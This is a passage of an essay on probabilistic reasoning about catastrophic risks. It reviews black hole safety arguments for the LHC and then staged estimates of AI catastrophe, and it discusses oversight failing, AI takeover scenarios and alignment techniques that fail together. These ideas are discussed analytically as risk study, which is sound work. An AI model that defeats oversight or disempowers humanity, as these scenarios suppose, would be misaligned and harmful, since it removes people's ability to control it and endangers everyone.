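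The first argument is that any black holes a collider produced would decay. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off radiation, and physicists have since derived the effect in several ways. A more general argument from quantum mechanics is that anything will decay unless a conservation law prevents it. No such law would protect a black hole made from ordinary particles, so it should vanish in about 10^−27 seconds.

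The second argument supposes that the first is wrong and the black holes are stable. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that make them are charged. Cosmic rays would have made the same black holes, and matter slows charged objects, so the Earth would have stopped the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones. The Earth and the Sun have both survived. The argument doesn't cover only those black holes that lose their charge, and the process that would remove the charge relies on quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which the charge disappears but the black hole does not decay, though they accept that present knowledge doesn't strictly rule one out.

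The third argument covers the case where both of the others are wrong, so the black holes are stable and neutral. Neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth, while some made at the LHC would be slow enough to stay and grow. How fast they grow depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its normal strength. If that is less than about 20 billionths of a metre, a black hole would take longer to become dangerous than the Sun will last. If it is more than about 1.5 billionths of a metre, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop them, but astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide a further check.

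In the slides for his talk *Black Holes at the LHC*, Mangano writes that "several independently-unlikely things must happen" before the third argument is needed. His list includes the absence of Hawking radiation and the loss of charge. These two are not independent, but their connection strengthens the case for safety. If Hawking radiation does not exist, the process that removes charge probably doesn't either, so the second argument is more likely to hold if the first has failed. The sequential formula uses this conditional probability.

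Ellis and colleagues reached the same conclusion about black holes, but their review adds little independent support. It relies on Giddings and Mangano's analysis, and Mangano helped write both. Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's Theory Division. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article, points out that the review also strengthened the wording, from Giddings and Mangano's no risk "of any significance" to "no conceivable danger".

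The grid shows what happens to each argument if a premise is false.

| Premise, if false | Decay | Charge | White dwarfs and neutron stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black holes give off Hawking radiation | fails | probably holds | holds |
| Any radiation is either normal or absent, not just weaker at first | fails | fails if charge is still lost | may fail |
| Cosmic rays make black holes at the estimated rate | holds | may fail | may fail |
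| Very small black holes interact with matter as calculated | holds | holds | may fail |
| Our own survival is good evidence | holds | fails | mostly holds |

Giddings and Mangano tried to protect the third row by assuming the least favourable mixture of cosmic rays they considered possible. The main published challenge to their analysis concerns the second row.

### Plaga's scenario

In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, the astrophysicist Plaga (2008) changed one assumption, about how small black holes radiate. In the usual theory, a small black hole radiates intensely and vanishes. In a theory by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, a very small black hole hardly radiates at all, and its radiation grows with its mass. Such a black hole might last for a second or more, long enough to start growing.

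In Plaga's example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches a mass of about a kilogram within three milliseconds. By then its radiation is strong enough to push back the matter falling in, so it stops growing and turns everything it absorbs from then on into heat. It gives off about 50 million billion watts, a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun, and would continue for longer than the Sun will last.

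This would be a disaster for the Earth but would hardly affect a white dwarf. The star would lose about 10,000 times as much energy through ordinary cooling as the black hole gave off inside it, and the black hole would take more than ten billion times the star's present age to consume it. Old white dwarfs could therefore contain such black holes without astronomers noticing. The change to the theory of radiation defeats the first argument, because the black hole lives too long, and the third, because the black hole stops growing too soon. Plaga also assumes that the black hole quickly loses its charge, which defeats the second.

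Plaga also raised a separate objection to the third argument. Giddings and Mangano calculated how white dwarfs stop black holes with at least three times the mass at which quantum effects on gravity take over, but lighter ones might interact with matter less than expected and fly through the star.

### The reply

In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano answered that the scenario contradicts itself. In any number of dimensions, the power of Hawking radiation is inversely proportional to the square of the black hole's radius. Plaga's black hole has a radius of about a ten-millionth of a metre, for which the formula gives about a tenth of a microwatt. Plaga's figure is 10^23 times larger.

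They traced the difference to the relation between mass and radius. In ordinary gravity, a black hole of between 1 and 100,000 kilograms would be at least a million billion times smaller than Plaga's, and so enormously hotter. They argued that he had applied a radiation formula that assumes this tiny radius to a black hole with a far larger one. His scenario therefore starts by assuming weaker radiation than normal but ends with much stronger radiation than normal.

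They also did not think that radiation could hold back a black hole's growth inside a white dwarf, so their bounds from white dwarfs would still apply even if they ignored the inconsistency. They found it implausible that the new theory would differ so much from the standard one for black holes this large, and said they would explain why later. They complained that Plaga had misquoted them, and that he had cited William Unruh's doubts about Hawking radiation but not Unruh's more recent support for it. They concluded that their original results remained robust.

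Plaga corrected the quotation in a 2009 revision, added Unruh's later remarks, and rejected the rest. He wrote that the figure of a tenth of a microwatt comes from the standard theory, which his scenario replaces. He had used the standard formula only to set the strength of the new radiation at one particular mass. On white dwarfs, he answered that Giddings and Mangano had derived their results by assuming no Hawking radiation. He also noted that they had not addressed his point about lighter black holes.

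Plaga's first answer is weaker than it looks, because he gets the enormous power in his example by using the ordinary formula at a mass where the black hole is still far larger than the formula assumes. He himself writes that nobody knows which formula applies in that range. The complaint about lighter black holes is stronger, because it doesn't depend on his scenario and the reply doesn't answer it.

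Casadio, Harms and a colleague then used their own theory to argue against catastrophic growth. Plaga agrees with their calculation for the values they used, but objects that they gave no reason to exclude larger values of one parameter, the length over which the extra dimension curves. He calculates that growth becomes catastrophic when this length exceeds about 15 millionths of a metre, and experiments had ruled out only values above 44 millionths. By 2009 the remaining dispute was mostly about the size of this unmeasured length.

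### Putting numbers on the three arguments

None of these physicists gave a probability that their arguments fail, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the decay argument fails. In a share s of those cases, something like Plaga's scenario is true and the other two arguments fail as well. In the remaining cases, each of the other two fails independently 1 time in 1,000. Then

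P(all three fail) = 0.001 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.001 × 0.001)

| Share s of decay failures that defeat all three arguments | Probability that all three fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The result depends almost entirely on s. Someone who would have put s at 1 in 10 after reading Plaga, but is 99% sure that the reply rules out his scenario and anything like it, should now put s at about 1 in 1,000, a hundredfold reduction. The reply can't restore the original one in a billion unless the reader is almost certain that it is right.

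A disaster would also require that the LHC can make black holes, which Giddings and Mangano call a somewhat unlikely possibility. If we give that a 1 in 10 chance, and the other figures hold when it is true, every entry in the table falls by a factor of ten. With s at 1 in 1,000, the upper bound on the risk is then about 1 in 10 million, or 650 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people alive in 2008. The bound is 65,000 expected deaths with s at 1 in 10, and less than one with no shared failures.

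Ord and colleagues considered a society that accepts up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no grounds for such a low figure without a further argument. Kent used a much stricter standard, calculating that matching British rules on radioactive waste would require a risk well below 1 in 10^15 a year. No entry in the table comes close to that.

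Many physicists would start with a much smaller number than 1 in 1,000, because the decay argument fails only if some basic principles of quantum mechanics do. Giddings and Mangano call such a failure "exceedingly improbable, if not impossible". Starting with 1 in a million would make every figure above a thousand times lower. But the history of the safety case is a reason for caution, because other physicists cast doubt on two earlier assurances about black holes within a year or two of each.

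### What running the LHC has added

The LHC has produced collisions for more than a decade with no apparent catastrophe, but this is weak direct evidence of safety. Ten such years show, at 95% confidence, only that the chance of catastrophe is below about 26% a year. They provide little evidence against slow catastrophes, since a stable black hole might take thousands or billions of years to do noticeable damage. And if a fast catastrophe had happened, nobody would be here to record it.

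Cosmic rays provide a far longer record. Ellis and colleagues estimated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth, at LHC energies or above, have already repeated the LHC's whole planned programme about 100,000 times. The figure is about a billion for the Sun and 10^31 for the visible universe. But these collisions produce fast objects and the LHC can produce slow ones, so Giddings and Mangano needed evidence from white dwarfs.

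The LHC's searches for black holes are more informative than the fact that it has run without disaster. Under some theories it would have made as many as one black hole a second, and the searches have found none. This makes it less likely that the LHC can make black holes at all. But the most striking signal physicists expected was the burst of particles from a decaying black hole. A search for such bursts works best if the decay argument is sound, and Plaga warns that longer-lived black holes might leave much less spectacular traces. The search results are therefore most reassuring about black holes that decay quickly, which would have been harmless anyway.

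The safety question would arise again for larger colliders. CERN's *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) examines a possible successor to the LHC that would eventually collide particles at about seven times the LHC's design energy. The cosmic-ray energy needed to match a collider rises with the square of the collider's energy, so matching this one requires cosmic rays about 50 times as energetic as those that match the LHC. Such rays exist, but they are much rarer.

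Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, assessed the safety of a collider of this energy. They calculated how many black holes the Earth would trap and how fast these would grow, then looked for constraints from white dwarfs and neutron stars. They ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) cites their work instead of offering a new analysis, and reports that with more than six dimensions the growth would take longer than the lifetime of the solar system.

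Sokolov and Pshirkov's approach is close to that of Giddings and Mangano, so it shares many of the same premises. They also assume that the black holes are absolutely stable. Plaga's black holes radiate weakly at first and strongly later, so the analysis for the larger collider doesn't cover his scenario either.

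## Multiplied arguments about AI catastrophe

Nearly all physicists thought the risks in the collider arguments were tiny, but many people put the chance that AI will destroy humanity or take control of its future at several percent or more. A comment on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay by the alignment researcher Max Harms, cites a 2024 survey of AI experts in which the median estimate was 5%.

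Wrongly assuming independence causes a smaller proportional error when probabilities are this large than when failures are rare. But the published estimates of AI catastrophe multiply four, five or eight numbers, and the errors build up.

### Eight reasons to expect safety

Hanania's *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* (2023) argues that people who expect AI to kill everyone have to be right on every disputed point, while sceptics need to be right on only one. He lists eight reasons for doubt that don't sound crazy to him, with probabilities he says he made up.

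| Reason | Chance it is true | Chance it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% | 75% |
| Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial | 30% | 70% |
| AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% | 75% |
| AI is simply benevolent | 10% | 90% |
| AI finds it useful to negotiate with us and keep us around | 10% | 90% |
| Powerful AIs keep one another in check | 10% | 90% |
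| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% | 65% |
| We are fundamentally mistaken about what intelligence is | 35% | 65% |

Multiplying the last column gives

0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.121

or about 12%. Hanania then multiplies by 60% twice, to allow for the chances that nothing can be done and that politics would prevent it, and reaches 4%. The 4% is the chance that AI is an existential risk and we can do something about it. His estimate of the catastrophe itself is still 12%.

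The product is valid only if the eight reasons are independent, and Hanania admits that some overlap. He asks whether the third reason is just part of the second, and says the first and eighth are similar. If the third can be true only when the second is, and the first only when the eighth is, then the first and third add nothing, and the product of the other six is about 22%.

If we know only the separate probabilities, the Fréchet bounds put the chance that all eight reasons are wrong anywhere from 0 to 65%.

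Even a moderate connection between the reasons raises the chance that they are all wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the sceptics' general picture of AI is right. If it is, each reason is one and a half times as likely to be true as Hanania says, and if it isn't, each is half as likely. The average probability of each reason stays the same, but the chance that all eight are wrong rises to about 20%.

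Hanania acknowledges that anyone can divide the arguments differently. He thinks that listing the ways to solve alignment, each with its own probability, would make the case for doom look weaker. But dividing a reason into parts should not change the total probability unless we learn something by doing it. Suppose someone thinks alignment is 30% likely to be easy. If they then list three ways it could be easy, give each a 20% chance, and multiply the chances of failure, they will get 49% instead.

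The calculation also assumes that each reason, if true, removes the danger completely. Hanania says that AIs keeping one another in check could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities. If catastrophe still had a 5% chance when at least one reason was true, the overall probability would rise from 12% to about 16.5%.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), also multiply, but they ask a different question at each step. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years:

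- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- Oversight: we can reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy us.

They estimate the chance that the first fails, then the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Multiplying these estimates follows the chain rule, so the failures don't need to be independent. If the estimates are right and the list is complete, the product is the probability of destruction.

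The same method would fix Hanania's list. If the third reason is part of the second, it has zero chance of being true when the second is false, so it doesn't change the product.

The table shows the results for five imagined forecasters. Each percentage for a way to survive assumes that the ways to its left have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
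|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also consider someone who gives each way to survive between 5% and 25%. The chance of destruction is then between 32% and 81%. (The paper prints 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is 0.32.)

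Disagreements at each step compound. The pessimist thinks each of the four ways to survive is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable because each way to survive faces difficulties. They argue that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance can get below 5% only by thinking there is more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight would save us if both plateaus fail.

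The later figures are the hard ones to choose. Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges facing the four ways to survive are structurally independent, but they later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. AI systems in conflict with humanity will be harder to control, so oversight is more likely to fail if alignment has failed. If the alignment fan's 40% for oversight was a judgement about oversight in general, and the figure should be 20% once alignment has failed, the chance of destruction rises from 21.6% to 28.8%.

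Improving one factor can also make another worse. Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident is one of the likelier routes to a ban on further research. A safety technique that prevents accidents could therefore help oversight but make a ban less likely, and could raise or lower the product overall.

### Overlooked ways to survive

The product covers only the listed ways to survive. In a published commentary, Dung describes a way to survive that he thinks Cappelen and colleagues partly neglect. Many superhuman AI systems might exist, none aligned with human aims and some beyond human control, but each might stop the others from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues count such a stalemate as a kind of oversight, but Dung thinks this stretches the term because humans may not be overseeing anything.

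Dung concludes that the method tends to overestimate the risk and so gives an upper bound. The more traditional method adds up the probabilities of particular routes to destruction, with each probability excluding the cases already counted. It tends to miss some routes and so gives a lower bound. He recommends using both. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

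One reply is to add a fifth way to survive, defined as anything not already listed. Dung answers that this completes the list but doesn't help anyone estimate the probability of catastrophe, since nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. For an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, though, a reader can give the unlisted ways to survive a probability of zero, because leaving them out can only raise the estimate, whereas leaving out unknown dangers could make it too low.

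The result is an upper bound only if the other figures are not too optimistic. If an overlooked fifth way of avoiding catastrophe would save us in 20% of the cases where the other four fail, the moderate optimist's 6.25% risk falls to 5%. But if oversight has a 30% chance of working after the other three have failed, instead of 50%, the true risk is 7%, even with the fifth way included. Dung's argument deals only with the error from leaving out ways of avoiding catastrophe, not the error from wrong conditional probabilities.

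### From 90% at each stage to 59%

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and divided its argument into five stages. The blogger points out that even someone who gives each stage a 90% chance of going wrong should put the chance of all five going wrong at only 59%. At 80% per stage, the chance is about one in three.

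The reviewer's own figures are much more hopeful. As Harms sets them out in his reply, the chances of being saved at each stage are:

- 10% that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents
- 70% that ordinary training makes them safe enough
- 70% that better alignment methods work if ordinary training doesn't
- 60% that near misses lead people to shut the AI down if alignment has failed
- 20% that the AI can't kill or disempower everyone even then

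The chance that none of these saves us is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

One objection to such a product is that errors in the separate figures are likely to be correlated. All five figures come from one person's picture of AI, and if that picture is too hopeful about one stage, it is probably too hopeful about the others. The chain rule allows the stages to depend on one another, and the reviewer says that each figure assumes the earlier safeguards have failed, but this does not correct an error that the figures share.

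Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the three middle safeguards (ordinary training, better methods and near misses) fail 10%, 10% and 20% of the time. If it is hard, they fail 50%, 50% and 60% of the time. The averages are 30%, 30% and 40%, the same as in the review. But once ordinary training has failed, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 83%, so better methods fail 43% of the time instead of 30%. If they fail too, alignment is almost certainly hard, and the chance that near misses don't save us rises from 40% to 58%. With the first and last stages unchanged, the total probability is 5.5%, about twice the reviewer's figure.

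The effect is smaller for someone who is pessimistic about every stage. Suppose the chance of things going wrong is equally likely to be 99% at every stage or 81% at every stage, for an average of 90%. The chance of all five stages going wrong is then 65%, whereas multiplying the five averages gives 59%.

The reviewer may already have allowed for such connections, but Harms doubts it, because some evidence appears at more than one stage. For example, the reviewer cites reinforcement learning, in which rewards steer an AI's behaviour, as a reason to expect better alignment methods to work. But a reader at that stage is already supposing that ordinary training of this kind has failed.

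Harms suggests merging the two alignment stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which leaves the product unchanged. Readers can then consider whether they would have given 91% if asked directly how likely we are to solve alignment. If better methods had only a 30% chance of working after ordinary training had failed, the product would be about 6%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Harms says the review commits the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for a common misuse of staged estimates. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes the original example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which makes about 2% overall.

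By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 75%. The low starting figure may have been reasonable, but a candidate who survives four stages he was expected to lose is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. If Trump had a 50% chance of passing the first stage and an 80% chance of passing each later one given the earlier successes, his overall chance would have been 16%.

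*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes three problems that Yudkowsky identified. People set the later conditional probabilities too low because they struggle to imagine how much a run of surprises would change their minds. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky advised against ever using the method. He had used as a bad example Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that all his figures were conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He added that he knew of no other route to revival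 likely enough to matter, and that he had wanted cryonics to work.

Kaufman conceded part of the criticism. He agreed that it is hard to update far enough on imagined successes, and that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. But he argues that two bad examples don't discredit a method that businesses use all the time. A company can estimate what share of its website's visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares who complete each step, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the overall share.

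Kaufman is right that the multiplication is sound. But the company can measure the conditional probabilities it needs by counting how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe. A person estimating the fifth stage has to imagine a world in which four hopes have already failed, and it is tempting to give the answer that seemed reasonable before any of them had.

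The review's 2.6% figure leaves out other routes to catastrophe, because it covers only AI that acts against human wishes. According to Harms, the reviewer separately puts the chance of catastrophe from people misusing AI at 8%, which could bring the total to nearly 11%.

### The reverse error

Staged reasoning can also make a catastrophe look too likely. In Harms's example, someone who assumes a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each year of the coming century ends up with a 63% chance of doom. As with nuclear war, each safe year is a reason to expect the next to be safer. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, the total risk over the century would be about 18%.

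Harms comes close to this error himself. He lists five things that must go right before near misses can save us, starting with people noticing that an AI is frightening and ending with a nearly permanent ban. He points out that five chances of 80% multiply to only about 33%, well below the reviewer's 60%. But if people had already noticed the danger and united to stop it, the later steps might be much more likely than 80%.

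Arguments that list many ways AI could destroy us have the same weakness. A reader of Hanania's essay objected that his method could just as easily prove we are doomed, because AI might kill us in many ways and we have to escape all of them. Suppose someone lists ten ways and gives each a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of escaping all ten is 35%, so the chance of destruction is 65%.

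But all ten ways might depend on the same condition, such as powerful AI having goals that conflict with ours. If that condition has a 20% chance, and each way has a 50% chance when the condition holds, each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of destruction is just under 20%. Multiplying understates the chance that connected items all turn out the same way, which is why the 65% figure is too high and why Hanania's product may be too low.

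This leaves a disagreement about which list is appropriate. A commenter on Harms's essay argues that the case for doom depends on several things being true, so it fails if any one of them is false. Harms replies in effect that the stages are not all necessary, because human control could also end through misuse, gradual loss of influence or something nobody has foreseen. Anyone who uses a staged estimate has to show that the catastrophe can't happen if any stage is skipped.

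### Safety techniques that may fail together

Developers often plan to use several safety techniques at once, so that one can work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Florian Mai examine how much this helps. Suppose ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and catastrophe requires all of them to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 10%, which is worse than relying on a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

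Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for training or designing safe AI with seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Examples of the conditions are sudden jumps in AI's abilities and good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over to new situations. They found the most overlap among the three techniques that are cheapest to adopt:

- training on human ratings of an AI's answers
- training on ratings from another AI
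- training a stronger AI on the judgements of a weaker supervisor

All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the second and third also share a sixth. Six of the seven techniques could fail if training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Other combinations look better. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In another technique, researchers find and alter the patterns inside an AI that represent ideas such as honesty. According to the paper's summary table, these two techniques share only one of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai suggest more research on using them together, though nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

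These counts don't measure correlation. A condition is on the list if it gives a technique some non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques can share a condition and still fail in different cases. Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely each condition is. They call their analysis exploratory, and the entries are open to dispute. For instance, the table marks one technique, iterated amplification, as free of two weaknesses that it may have according to the text.

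Whatever the exact entries, they recommend that research often favour a technique that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that fails for the same reasons. Suppose the first technique fails 10% of the time. If a second technique also fails 10% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when the first has failed, both fail 8% of the time. If the second instead fails 20% of the time whether or not the first has failed, both fail only 2% of the time.

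The same issue arises in computer security. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers the use of generative models to write, defend and test software. If the same kind of model does all three jobs, a flaw that it misses can get past every stage.
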